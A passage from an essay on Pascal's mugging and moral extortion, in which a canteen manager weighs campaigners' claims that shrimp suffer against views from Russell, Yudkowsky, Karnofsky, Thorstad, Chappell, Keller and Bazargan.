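Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, takes up this worry. Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him that a gang of muggers preys on people who maximise expected utility, and that at this rate he will lose his wallet again tomorrow. Pascal is delighted, because another mugging means another gain in expected utility. Arnauld urges him to plan ahead, but the plan with the highest expected utility, given Pascal's current beliefs and values, is to hand over the wallet whenever the offer looks favourable. He would have done this anyway, so by his own standards nobody is exploiting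 him.

The canteen manager's case is different if the harms are moderate. Suppose ten campaigners visit her each year, each sincerely objecting to a different practice. One claim in 100 is true. Ignoring a true claim causes a harm of 1,000, and giving up a practice costs 5. The expected harm from ignoring a claim is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, twice the cost of complying, so under the rule she should comply with all ten. This costs her 50 a year and prevents, on average, a harm of 100.

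Then people learn that she always complies, and some invent claims for their own benefit. A chicken wholesaler tells her that beef production does terrible harm, and a cook who hates peeling mushrooms tells her that mushrooms suffer. Eventually she is getting 990 false claims a year on top of the ten sincere ones. Complying with all of them costs 5,000 and still averts only 100.

| What she does | Claims a year | Cost of complying | Harm that continues | Total loss |
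| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores every claim | 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Complies, and nobody notices | 10 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Complies, and everybody knows | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |

Far fewer than 990 liars could do this. Ten false claims are enough to wipe out the benefit of complying, because at 20 claims a year the burden of complying is 100, equal to the harm it averts.

Unlike Pascal, the manager is losing by her own standards, because her credence no longer fits her evidence. Only one claim in 10,000 is now true, so her credence in a typical claim should be 0.01%. The expected harm from ignoring it is then 0.1, far below the cost of complying, which is 5. If she updates, she stops complying. But the false claims still do damage, because she also stops listening to the ten sincere campaigners, unless she can tell them apart from the rest, and the harm of 100 a year resumes.

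Updating does not end the exploitation, because a single false claimant can name a harm ten times larger, while it takes thousands of false claims to lower her credence tenfold. With a credence of 0.01%, she should comply once the stated stakes exceed 5/0.0001, or 50,000, so the wholesaler says 60,000. If this works and brings in another 9,000 false claims, her credence should fall to 0.001%, and the next wholesaler has to name a figure above 500,000.

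This escalation assumes that she finds a claim about 60,000 as credible as a claim about 1,000. In the example she has reason to find the larger claim less credible, because no sincere campaigner names a figure that high. In real life she doesn't know in advance how large the true claims are, and someone who had discovered a wrong on that scale would have to name a figure that high.

Russell considers whether an agent can protect herself by allowing for her own mistakes. Suppose that half of all muggers have a 10<sup>−16</sup> chance of being honest and half have a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance, but Pascal cannot tell which is which. Whatever he guesses, the average chance is about 5 × 10<sup>−17</sup>. Suppose also that his wallet is worth one happy day to him. A mugger asks for his estimate, then promises enough happy days to give him a 50% return on the wallet if the estimate is right. If Pascal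 guesses the higher figure, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> days. At the average chance, that promise is worth about 0.75 of a day, so Pascal should keep the wallet. If he guesses the lower figure, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> days, which are worth more than 7,500, so he should pay.

Pascal should therefore plan to turn away the muggers who strike him as honest and pay the ones who strike him as especially dishonest, which he admits seems bizarre. He objects that if his guesses are worthless, he should ignore them. Arnauld replies that real guesses are worth something and that Pascal may misjudge how much. In more realistic versions, the allowance for error can be larger, but it is still finite, so a mugger who promises enough still gets the money.

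### Threats and arguments

Whether any of this is extortion depends on how closely a claim about an existing harm resembles a threat. Suppose that ten people a year threaten to do harm of 1,000 unless the manager pays them 5, and that one in 100 such people would carry out the threat. The numbers are the same as for the ten sincere campaigners, so if she takes each case separately, she should pay. But if everyone knows that she never pays, hardly anyone has a reason to threaten her, and both the payments and the harm drop to almost nothing.

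This works only if her reputation reaches people before they make threats. Refusing someone who has already made one is riskier. *Moral Coercion* (Bazargan 2014) mentions Benjamin Sachs's point that making a threat gives a person a motive to carry it out.

Now suppose the manager becomes just as well known for ignoring moral arguments. The campaigners stop coming, but if shrimp suffer, the harm of 100 a year in the example continues, because the campaigners were never causing it. She is also less likely to hear about the harm.

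One reason for refusing threats does apply here, which is that a reputation for giving in attracts more demands. Most of the 1,000 claims exist only because she complies, and they would disappear if she were known to be hard to persuade. But while she needs to resist claims that offer only numbers, she still needs to respond to evidence, since good evidence that a practice does terrible harm is a reason to stop doing it. A policy towards threats doesn't need this distinction, because good evidence that an extortionist means what he says gives her more reason to wish she had deterred him.

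Another reason to refuse extortionists is that paying them rewards wrongdoing and may finance more of it. This reason applies to the wholesaler who invents facts about beef, but not to the shrimp campaigner, who has done nothing wrong and gets no money if the dish is dropped.

A speaker's request can also be evidence about whether her claim is true. Hiller and Hasan point out that a being with unlimited powers would be unlikely to want Pascal's wallet, whereas an ordinary swindler would want it. If someone without such powers is, say, 1,000 times as likely to attempt the mugging as someone with them, then Pascal should respond to the attempt by dividing his odds that the mugger has them by 1,000. They conclude that the mugger's testimony should not raise Pascal's credence at all. The same reasoning gives the manager little reason to doubt the campaigner, because someone who had found good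 evidence that shrimp suffer would ask canteens to stop serving them. The manager has more reason to doubt a chicken wholesaler who says the same thing, because he could gain sales whether or not shrimp suffer.

So "extortion" fits Yudkowsky's stranger, who makes a threat, and loosely fits the false claimants, who exploit the manager's conscience for their own ends. The manager may still feel that even a sincere campaigner has left her no choice, and philosophers have written about people who deliberately put others in that position.

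### When someone arranges the facts

*Moral Blackmail and the Family* (Keller, 2016) defines moral blackmail as wrongfully forcing someone to do something by manipulating her circumstances so that anything else would be morally wrong. *Sit-ins, Blockades, and Lock-ons* (Lai, 2024) adapts two of Keller's examples. In one, a man going on holiday leaves his dog on the doorstep of a friend who has refused to look after it, knowing that the friend thinks it wrong to let a dog die. In the other, an official who is cutting teachers' pay announces the cut just before the exams, because the teachers know that a strike then would hurt their pupils most.

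Keller thinks this kind of pressure is common and helps to keep women and girls doing most of the care within families. He also accuses policy makers of using it to shift caring duties from the state to relatives. *Fiduciary Duties and Moral Blackmail* (Keller 2018) extends the account to fiduciaries, people whose role obliges them to look after someone else's interests. Lai is troubled that morality appears to reward the blackmailer. The friend has to feed the dog, and the owner learns that the trick works, much as the wholesaler learns that making claims about beef works.

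Bazargan's term "moral coercion" covers a related group of cases. A wrongdoer arranges things so that you can prevent only one of two harms to other people, expecting your conscience to make you choose the lesser harm, which is the one the wrongdoer wants. For example, a villain threatens to kill fifty hostages unless you kill one innocent person she has a grudge against. Other cases involve no demand, as when the villain shields herself with three children while she kills her enemy, so that you can stop her only by shooting through them.

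In Bazargan's view, the wrongdoer "hacks" the victim's aims. Because the victim cares about preventing harm, she is put in a position where she would prevent more of it if she cared less. Ordinary coercion exploits a person's self-interest in a similar way, but she may still defy it and accept the harm to herself. If she has decisive moral reason to do what the wrongdoer wants, however, she isn't permitted to refuse. The hostage-taker can't exploit someone who believes that killing the innocent is absolutely forbidden, because that person won't kill to prevent other killings.

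The friend with the dog on his doorstep has both a duty and a grievance. *Objectionable Obligations* uses its title phrase for such cases, in which a duty seems to bind someone who has a moral complaint about being bound by it. The manager may feel this way about the shrimp, but nobody has done to her what the dog's owner did to his friend, because the shrimp were already in her freezer when the campaigner arrived. It would have been moral blackmail if the campaigner had left a tank of live shrimp outside the kitchen door and driven away.

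One of Bazargan's minor examples is closer to her situation. A bomb-maker has negligently lost a bomb in a populated area. A villain knows where it is, but will reveal the location only if the bomb-maker first kills the villain's enemy. As with the shrimp, the bomb-maker herself would have caused the greater harm, and the villain has true information about it. This is coercion because the villain withholds the information, whereas the campaigner shares hers freely.

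If what the manager ought to do depends on her evidence, a liar may be able to give her a duty that suits him by changing that evidence, without changing the facts. Bazargan counts such cases as moral coercion but sets them aside, on the grounds that philosophers need to understand the sincere cases first. Bazargan also sets aside cases in which giving in wrongs no third party, such as a demand for a thousand dollars to spare an innocent person's life. Yudkowsky's mugging falls into both categories unless the stranger really has the powers he claims, so the theory of moral coercion does not yet cover it.

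Lai uses two protests to ask when pressure of this kind is acceptable. In Queensland, members of Stop Adani locked themselves to railway tracks, so that coal trains could not run without killing or badly injuring them. In Washington, anti-abortion activists chained themselves together inside a clinic. Lai assumes for illustration that exporting the coal is wrong and that providing abortions is not. On those assumptions, only the second group's protest was moral blackmail, because it made a permissible act impermissible. The first group only gave the mining company a further reason to do what it already ought to do. Lai adds that protesters should endanger only themselves and should have a goal worth the disruption, which getting an apology for a curt email by chaining oneself to the sender's door would not be.

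In an example from Bazargan, pressuring someone likewise wrongs nobody. A racist refuses to save a drowning person because of the person's race, until someone threatens to devote his life to charity for that race if she doesn't. She already had a duty to save the person, so he does not wrong her by using her mistaken beliefs.

On either account, the manager can't tell whether the pressure on her is wrongful until she knows whether she already has the duty. A protester who chains himself to her freezer is adding to a duty she already has if the claim about shrimp is true, but may be blackmailing her if it is false. She can't tell which from her resentment, because she would feel much the same in either case.

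### When nobody is trying to exploit anyone

Even if the manager could identify and turn away every liar, some of the honest campaigners would have overestimated the harm or its probability. If she gave priority to whoever stated the highest product of the two, she would tend to favour those who had overestimated the most.

Russell describes honest people in this position. They want to do as much good as they can, and they know that certain nets protect children from deadly fevers. They could instead pay for an attempt to build "magical machines" that would probably fail but would help far more people if they worked. They are estimating the benefit as well as they can, and nobody has inflated it to offset their low credence, as the mugger does.

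Estimates of very small probabilities can be biased upwards. Suppose someone is as likely to overestimate a probability tenfold as to underestimate it tenfold. If the true figure is 10<sup>−15</sup>, her estimates might be 10<sup>−16</sup>, 10<sup>−15</sup> and 10<sup>−14</sup>. Their average is 3.7 × 10<sup>−15</sup>, nearly four times too high, because the overestimate is off by much more in absolute terms than the underestimate. An expected value based on such estimates can therefore be badly inflated even if nobody has lied and the estimator isn't optimistic in the ordinary sense.

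The problem can arise without a second person. Hiller and Hasan's mugger tells the reader that anyone can imagine him as the next person they will talk to, silently offering a fantastic reward for their wallet. Similarly, the manager may wonder, without anyone prompting her, whether the dishwasher is conscious and whether every hot cycle causes it agony on a scale no animal could experience. If she gives the idea any probability above zero and imagines a large enough agony, the rule requires her to wash up by hand. Because the idea is her own, there is no one to deter from making the claim, and she can't dismiss it by pointing to a speaker's motives.

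Balfour (2020), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, shows that this becomes much worse when the stakes come from respectable research. The mugger approaches a descendant of Pascal in a pub and gives him academic work on the long-term future. Earth may remain habitable for about a billion years, which allows ten quadrillion future lives if a billion people are alive at any time. The mugger then says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will end all this. He says the brewery that makes Pascal's beer also develops vaccines and needs only another £2 to pay its electricity bill and finish the cure, so Pascal can save humanity by buying him a pint.

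Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and, if it is real, gives the story about the brewery one in a million. The probability that both are true is one in a quadrillion, so buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation. He objects that humanity is 99% likely to die out early for some other reason. That reduces the figure to a tenth of a life, or 2,000 days at the mugger's rate of 20,000 days per life (the dialogue gives 200, apparently a slip). That is still a lot for the price of a pint, so he buys it.

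The research in this story supports only *S*. The claims about the plague and the brewery are as baseless as the mugger's claims in Bostrom's story, and Pascal's credences in them are guesses. A canteen manager can be misled in a similar way. The figure of 450 billion farmed shrimp is sound, and after checking it she may feel that she has checked the campaigner's claim, even though she has learned nothing about whether shrimp suffer.

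Balfour's mugger then warns Pascal that the argument applies even without a mugger, because every action has some minute chance of ending humanity. If Pascal drives to one shop, he might collide with an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies with an equally silly story about the other shop, whose bright orange packaging might make its customers a little more aggressive, and some of them may one day hold high office. He hopes that all such risks balance out, so that he can shop where he likes. The mugger answers that they are very unlikely to balance exactly, and that with so many lives at stake, the smallest difference decides the matter. Pascal will have to think constantly about which of his actions is least likely to destroy humanity, and he must commit murder if that is the least risky option.

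Some of Yudkowsky's first readers had the same disagreement. One thought that refusing to pay the five dollars was as likely to save the simulated people as to kill them. Another replied that the man had said what he would do, and that people keep their word more often than chance.

Hiller and Hasan argue that such risks cancel out. Their "many muggers" response adapts a familiar reply to Pascal's wager, which is that for every god who rewards belief, one can imagine another who rewards disbelief. Someone else in the alley might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days because he kept his wallet. The mugger has drawn attention to one remote possibility, but countless others favor keeping the wallet, and Pascal has no reason to think they are worth less in total. He can therefore ignore the remote possibilities on both sides and decide on ordinary grounds.

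This response requires Pascal to treat two totals as equal because he can't tell which is larger. Balfour's mugger would object that the totals may still differ. Hiller and Hasan accept that their reply works against Balfour only where the risks really are symmetrical, though they think at least some of them are.

They don't think every small risk is canceled by an equal chance of the opposite effect. Driving a car could conceivably improve the climate, but it is more likely to harm it, so the driver has a reason to avoid frivolous trips. The manager can likewise ask which effect is more likely. She has no more reason to think that a hot wash torments the dishwasher than that it gives the machine great pleasure, so she can run it with a clear conscience. The evidence that shrimp suffer is weak, but she has no comparable evidence that they benefit when farms kill them, so that risk doesn't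 cancel.

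## Whether a larger claimed harm should be believed less

Bostrom's mugger gets Pascal's wallet because he can raise the promised reward without lowering Pascal's credence. If the manager's credence fell fast enough as the claimed harm grew, a chicken wholesaler would gain nothing by exaggerating the harm. But she needs to know how fast her credence should fall, and she needs a reason for lowering it other than wanting to keep the shrimp.

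### How fast credence has to fall

Suppose her credence *p* is inversely proportional to the stated harm *S*, so that *p* = *k*/*S* for some constant *k*. Then the expected harm, *pS*, equals *k* whatever figure the speaker names. She finds a claim of a thousand times more harm a thousand times less credible, so she has no more reason to act on it than on the smaller claim.

Her credence doesn't protect her if it falls more slowly than the stakes rise. In the table below, she gives a credence of 1% to a claim with stakes of 1,000. In the first pair of columns, her credence falls in inverse proportion to the stakes. In the second pair, it falls in inverse proportion to their square root, so a claim with stakes a hundred times larger is ten times less credible.

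| Stated harm *S* | *p*, proportional fall | *pS* | *p*, square-root fall | *pS* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 1% | 10 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | 10 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.000001% | 10 | 0.001% | 10,000 |

Under the square-root rule, she gives the largest claim only one chance in 100,000 of being true, yet the expected harm has grown a thousandfold.

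Under the proportional rule, she should still drop the dish in every row if dropping it means a loss of 5, because *pS* is always 10. The rule only makes the size of the claim irrelevant. To resist large claims that come with no evidence, she also needs *k* to be smaller than the loss from doing what people ask.

### The leverage penalty

One reason to lower credence in proportion to the stakes, suggested by the economist Robin Hanson, is that very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of very many others. Yudkowsky (2013) works out the argument in *Pascal's Muggle*. In a world of *N* people where each person's fate depends on the decisions of at most 100 people, there are at most 100*N* links between a person and someone who decides her fate. (Yudkowsky allows roughly ten decisive occasions in a life and ten people involved in each.) Anyone who decides the fate of *X* people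 accounts for *X* of those links, so at most 100*N*/*X* people can have that much power. A person picked at random therefore has at most a 100/*X* chance of being one of them.

The more lives the mugger says five dollars will save, the less likely it is that this particular listener is the one who can save them. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty, to distinguish it from the complexity penalty that Solomonoff induction imposes on long programs. The mugger can avoid much of the complexity penalty by naming a huge number that a short program can generate, but the leverage penalty still grows with the number of lives.

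A mugger can still get small sums from someone who believes larger claims proportionally less. In one of Yudkowsky's dialogues, a mugger offers to save 3↑↑↑3 people for five dollars, and the listener puts the chance at exactly one in 3↑↑↑3. That comes to one expected life saved for five dollars, and the listener knows of better bargains. So the listener offers a penny to save a five-hundredth as many people. The chance is now 500 times higher, the expected benefit is still one life, and the mugger gets his penny. Likewise, if the manager's *k* is 1, anyone can get her to make a sacrifice of less than 1 without offering any evidence, and can then ask again.

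If harms of a thousand, a million, a billion and so on each add 1 to her expected loss, the total is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the complexity penalty, so that credence falls faster than the stakes rise. This should make the total finite.

### When strong evidence turns up

Yudkowsky also raises the main objection to the penalty, which is that someone who applies it can't respond even to a miracle. He calls such a person Pascal's Muggle, after the word for people without magic in the Harry Potter books. In his example, a mugger asks for five dollars to save a googolplex of lives (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros, and a googolplex is 1 followed by a googol of zeros). The listener puts the chance at about one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears a hole in the sky, and people in the next street start screaming. The listener is now willing to believe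 that the man has strange powers, but not that he will save a googolplex of people, and still refuses to pay.

The refusal follows from how evidence works. Evidence raises the odds of a claim by a factor equal to how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone who watches a coin land a hundred times can become confident of one exact sequence, though its probability beforehand was 2<sup>−100</sup>, because each toss doubles the odds of that sequence. But no one could gather enough evidence to raise the odds of a claim by a factor of a googolplex. Yudkowsky estimates that everything a person sees and hears in a century could not favour one hypothesis over another by more than a factor of 1 followed by 10<sup>26</sup> zeros. Long before the evidence seemed that strong, it would be more likely that the listener's brain had malfunctioned.

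In a second example, which involves no mugger, a physicist's colleague finds simple equations that fit all the telescope data on dark energy. If they are right, our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex of people, and whoever prevents a disaster today would be making all those lives possible. The physicist concludes that the equations must be false. This is worse than disbelieving a magician, because the physicist is using a rule meant to guard against swindlers to reject equations that fit the astronomical data.

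Yudkowsky then notes that the penalty may still allow sensible behaviour. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest than if he is lying. The listener's credence rises from 1/*S* to a billion divided by *S*, which is still almost nothing. But multiplying that credence by *S* lives gives a billion expected lives, so the evidence is enough to make the listener pay. Promising more lives would not have helped the mugger, because *S* cancels out.

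This would work fairly well for the canteen. If *k* is 1 and the dish is worth 5, the manager ignores bare assertions. If the campaigner then brings evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, *pS* rises to about 10 and the manager drops the dish. If a wholesaler claims a harm a million times larger but brings no evidence, the manager still ignores the claim.

Yudkowsky was still uneasy about someone handing over the money while almost certain that the mugger is lying. He would rather conclude that his original estimate was wrong. The mugger replies that if seeing the sky open would change Yudkowsky's mind, he can work backwards from that to a higher credence now, and pay now. Yudkowsky answers that he has limited time to think and can't foresee every flaw in his reasoning, so he will reconsider if somebody actually opens the sky, but not if somebody asks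 him to imagine it. He admits that this is logically incoherent. It still seems right, because otherwise anyone could get the benefit of evidence just by describing it. Yudkowsky offered the proposal as his best idea so far and called the problem wide open.

The objection is much weaker at the stakes people face in practice. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe might one day hold 10<sup>80</sup> centuries of life, and that its future depends on the hundred billion or so people who have lived on Earth so far. The leverage penalty gives a randomly chosen being a chance of about 10<sup>−68</sup> of belonging to such an influential group. Overcoming that penalty takes only as much evidence as the results of about 226 coin tosses provide, and he thinks people get that much by looking around and seeing that they are on Earth.

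### Whether the penalty fits moral claims

Hanson's argument applies to the brewery story in Balfour's dialogue, in which Pascal alone can save humanity by buying a pint. It does not apply to the campaigner's claim that shrimp matter, because no one would have unusual influence if that claim were true. Everyone who buys shrimp would be doing some harm, and the manager would be doing more than most because she buys more than most. By Williams's definition, many people share the responsibility for a moral catastrophe, so a claim that one is under way rarely implies that the listener is in a special position.

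She has some leverage, since she is one person buying 240,000 shrimp a year. But her delivery notes are ample evidence of that, and they would be the same if shrimp felt nothing. Yudkowsky points out that Hanson's reasoning also works on a network of causes and effects that doesn't mention people. On that version, her position is equally unusual whether or not shrimp matter, so the penalty gives no reason to prefer either view.

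*S* depends on how many animals she affects and how much each one matters. If the wholesaler exaggerates the number, she can check it. But suppose he claims instead that one shrimp's death is as bad as a thousand human deaths. This greatly raises the stakes without changing how many animals she affects, so Hanson's argument gives no reason to believe it less than the claim that a shrimp's death is as bad as one human death.

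A more general argument does cover claims like the wholesaler's. Suppose that before anyone complained, the manager would have put the expected harm of a dish on her menu (the average over every possibility, weighted by probability) at 2. Then she can't consistently have given a harm of 1,000 or more a probability above 2 in 1,000, because that possibility alone would have pushed the average above 2. For a harm of a million or more, the limit is 2 in a million. This is Markov's inequality, and it also applies when the doubt is about how much an animal matters.

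The inequality restricts only what she believed before she heard the evidence, and good evidence can raise her confidence well above that limit. It also requires her expected harm to be finite, which it isn't for someone who reasons like Yudkowsky's victims. The figure of 2 is also her own, and a person who remembers how ordinary it once was to buy sugar grown by slaves might start with a much higher one.

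### Pulling rough estimates towards a prior

Large figures also tend to be rough. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, bases a different proposal on this in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He objects to donors who multiply a few guesses together, note that the result is as likely to be too low as too high, and treat it as the expected value of a donation. He thinks they should first combine it with their prior, meaning what they would have expected before seeing the estimate.

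His simplest example is a choice between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate dealt with the same problem by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66 to each beer's real ones. Adding the same ten reviews to each restaurant would give the new one a score of (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66)/13, or about 3.97, and the old one about 4.70.

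Karnofsky applies a version with bell curves to charities and muggers. The prior has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so most actions have a value within one unit of 0. Someone estimates that an action is worth *X*, with an error whose standard deviation is *e*. Combining the prior and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance, gives an adjusted value of *X*/(1 + *e*²). If the estimate is so rough that the truth could easily be 0 or 2*X*, then *e* is about as large as *X*, and the adjusted value is *X*/(1 + *X*²). When *X* is large, this is just under 1/*X*, so a larger claim has a smaller adjusted value.

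That goes further than the leverage penalty, which only stops a bigger claim from counting for more. Karnofsky welcomes this result because he thinks a threat to harm one person should carry more weight than a threat to harm a hundred. But the formula also gives too little weight to good evidence, as the last column shows.

| Claimed value *X* | Adjusted value if the error is as large as *X* | Adjusted value if the error is a tenth of *X* |
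| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

An estimate of 1,000 that is accurate to within about 10% should count for a lot, but the formula reduces it to 0.1. This is the problem of Pascal's Muggle again, at stakes of only 1,000. It arises because the bell curve makes values far from the average so improbable that almost any other explanation of the estimate is more likely. A manager who used the bell curve would have decided in advance that no ordinary practice could be a catastrophe.

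Karnofsky mentions that the analysis also works on a logarithmic scale, where it behaves more sensibly. Suppose the manager's prior centres on a harm of 1, with a standard deviation of one power of ten. If an estimate of 1,000 could easily be wrong by three powers of ten, the middle of her revised range rises only to about 2. If the estimate is accurate to within a tenth of a power of ten, the middle is about 930. But if the error stays at one power of ten however large the claim is, the revised figure grows with the square root of the claim. A claim of 1,000 then counts as about 32 and a claim of a billion as about 32,000, so the speaker again gains by exaggerating. Whether the adjustment defeats a mugger therefore depends on whether his figures get less reliable as they get bigger, as they do when he is making them up.

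These revised figures are medians. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014) uses medians because distributions with a very large share of extreme possibilities produce unrealistically high averages, though it maintains that its qualitative points also hold for averages. Calculating expected value still requires the average, which a small chance of an enormous harm can dominate.

The result also depends on the choice of prior. Karnofsky concedes that it isn't clear whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with charities in general. He believes BeerAdvocate once used more than ten imaginary reviews, and that the rankings changed dramatically when it changed the number. The manager could compare the shrimp with other menu items, nearly all of them harmless as far as anyone knows, or with other practices that serious critics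 have called atrocities, in some cases rightly. These comparisons would give her very different answers, and she can't use a formula to choose between them.

Karnofsky trusts the intuitions behind his argument more than the formula. One is that if donors took the highest estimate at face value, a charity would do best to announce an impressive programme and withhold any details that might lower its estimate. The manager can apply the same reasoning without using bell curves. If she discounts rough figures, campaigners have a reason to show how they reached theirs.

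Russell's dialogue applies a similar correction to credences instead of values. It includes a more realistic case than the earlier one, in which Pascal can't tell two types of mugger apart. Here, Pascal is 95% confident that the right probability lies between 10<sup>−20</sup> and 10<sup>−12</sup>, with 10<sup>−16</sup> in the middle, and his guesses have a standard error of three powers of ten. When he meets a mugger and guesses 10<sup>−12</sup>, Arnauld tells him to divide that by 225, so that he will refuse a mugger who offers a hundredfold return but not one who offers a thousandfold return.

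The figure of 225 seems to be a slip. On those assumptions the middle of Pascal's revised range is about 1.7 × 10<sup>−15</sup>, but the average is about 2.6 × 10<sup>−12</sup>, slightly higher than his guess. The slight possibility that the mugger is far more trustworthy than he looks pulls the average up, and expected value depends on the average. So Pascal's doubts about his own judgement do not protect him here. Even with Arnauld's figure they would not protect him much, because his errors about the mugger's honesty do not depend on the size of the reward. Karnofsky's correction can grow with the claim because the error in the claim grows too.

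### Where the 1% comes from

According to Karnofsky, people defend large claims against this sort of doubt by granting that the estimate is 99.99% likely to be wrong, then pointing out that a 0.01% chance of something enormous is still enormous. They seldom explain why the chance should be as high as 0.01%.

The philosopher David Thorstad calls a similar move the "nontrivial probability gambit" in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025). A critic argues that a claim is implausible to begin with and that nobody has produced much evidence for it. The defender disputes neither point but replies that the claim deserves at least some nontrivial probability, which is enough given the stakes. His main example is the "time of perils" hypothesis, that the risk of human extinction is high now but will soon become very low and stay there. Many arguments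 for the overwhelming importance of the far future depend on it, because if the risk stays high, surviving one danger only protects humanity until the next.

Thorstad's targets include Chappell's *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025), which criticised an earlier paper of Thorstad's for concluding that the hypothesis was "probably false". Chappell argues that confidence in a low-stakes model of the world doesn't settle the expected value. Suppose the manager is 99% sure of a model in which the shrimp dish causes 1 unit of harm, and gives a 1% chance to a model in which it causes a million. The expected harm is about 10,001 units. If she becomes 99.9% sure of the first model, it is still about 1,001. To bring it below 5, she has to lower the chance she gives the second model to about four in a million.

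The arithmetic is correct, and it is a fair warning to anyone who calculates as if the most likely model were certain. But she has to have 1% credence in the high-stakes model itself. She could easily reach that figure by mistake if she is 99% sure of the low-stakes model and assigns the rest to the high-stakes one. The remaining 1% has to cover every way the low-stakes model could be wrong, including those in which the harm is 3 or the farms benefit the shrimp. Chappell draws on a 2010 paper by Toby Ord and others, who observed that when a calculation gives a disaster a tiny probability, the chance that the calculation is flawed may be much larger. They are right, but a flawed calculation doesn't make the disaster likely. If one such calculation in 1,000 is flawed, and a flaw would leave a one in a million chance of disaster, the possibility of a flaw adds only one in a billion to the risk.

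Thorstad first objects that anybody can make up more high-stakes possibilities, which he calls the naming game. The classic example is the many-gods objection to Pascal's Wager, which Hiller and Hasan adapted. Pascal argued that any chance of infinite happiness for believers is reason enough to believe in God, but there might instead be a god who sends believers to hell for amusement, or two possible gods, each of whom damns anyone who believes in the other. Thorstad adds a future in which everyone is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and another in which a dictator called Carol tortures every living thing. He thinks it would be silly to answer these by inventing a benevolent counterpart called Darryl and adding up the good and bad outcomes, and that one has to argue instead about how likely each possibility is.

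He is right about that, and the work is still necessary because the many-gods objection doesn't cancel everything out. Yudkowsky, like Balfour's mugger, denies that such chances balance exactly. Even if they did beforehand, he says in *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger's promise to save people would tip the balance, because someone who meant it would be slightly more or less likely to make it. Chappell had allowed for possibilities that reverse the stakes, but only if they are credible enough to offset the original one. He thinks the carols are far less credible than the time of perils.

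Thorstad's second objection is that very low probabilities are ordinary. The probabilities of claims that can't be true together add up to at most 1, so no more than 100 incompatible stories about the future can each have a 1% chance, and people can invent stories indefinitely. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument to a mugger who asks whether he could really make 3↑↑↑3 statements and be wrong only once. He couldn't, but if he raised the probability of every statement anyone put to him for that reason, the total would exceed 1. Detailed stories are especially unlikely. The strong versions of the time of perils hypothesis say that the risk is startlingly high, that it will fall within a few centuries, that it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and that it will stay down for perhaps a million years or longer. If each of these four parts had a one in ten chance given the parts before it,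 the whole story would have a one in 10,000 chance.

Thorstad also warns that the gambit weakens each time it is repeated. Suppose the stakes, *S*, are a million, and the manager allows a 1% chance that shrimp feel pain, a 1% chance that such pain matters that much if they do, and a 1% chance that her order makes any difference if both are true. Multiplying the stakes by all three probabilities gives 1, so she can keep the dish. This is a good reply when *S* is fixed, but it doesn't work against a speaker who can add six more zeros at will, so Thorstad still needs to insist on evidence for *S*.

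In a comment on Thorstad's post, Chappell replies that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible, so Thorstad can't treat his own low starting credence as the default and demand extensive argument from everybody else. Chappell adds that an implausible risk isn't always negligible, since homeowners buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. In his original post, he gives muggers' claims vanishingly low credence and says there is plenty of room for dispute about which other claims deserve the same. The two philosophers therefore agree about the mugger and the carols but disagree about whether the time of perils belongs in the same category.

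Thorstad's argument from addition works for rival stories about the future because only one of them can come true, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. It doesn't settle the manager's case, because most claims about moral catastrophe can be true together. Shrimp, insects and the dishwasher might all suffer, and a person could give 1% to each of a thousand such claims without contradicting herself. "Shrimp feel pain" is a simple claim without many competitors, and biologists have found receptors for harmful stimuli in the animals she serves, so a credence of several per cent has some basis. She has no such evidence about the dishwasher. If she gave its suffering a 1% chance, she would be making the number up, yet Chappell's calculation would still imply that she should wash up by hand.

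## How much a persuasive argument proves

A delivery note is easier for the manager to check than an argument. If the campaigner comes back with a long, orderly case about shrimp brains and she can't find anything wrong with it, she may feel obliged to believe it. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in his Slate Star Codex post *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* that people in her position are often right not to change their minds. He uses the title phrase to mean giving up on judging arguments in a field because one has learned that one's judgements there are worthless.

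When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and found it so obviously correct that he could barely bring himself to look for rebuttals. Then he read the rebuttals, and they seemed just as obviously correct, as did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He went on to read other crackpots, who all seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but one traced Noah's flood to the fall of Atlantis, another to a change in the Earth's orbit and another to a meteor strike. Most of them had to be wrong, so he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He now accepts what professors of archaeology say, and if someone shows him a good argument that the early Bronze Age was completely different, he will agree that it makes sense but won't change his mind.

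Alexander thinks uneducated people are in this position on most subjects. Any politician or crooked businessman could argue them into anything, so they protect themselves by rejecting whatever sounds weird. He suggests that many terrorists are engineers partly because a clever engineer has never been burned by an argument above his level, and so acts on a good argument for terrorism when he hears one. (People may be harder to persuade than this implies. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reports in The Splintered Mind's *What Types of Argument Convince People to Donate to Charity?* (2024) that he and his colleagues had failed to write a philosophical argument that raised donations before he helped run a contest to find one.)

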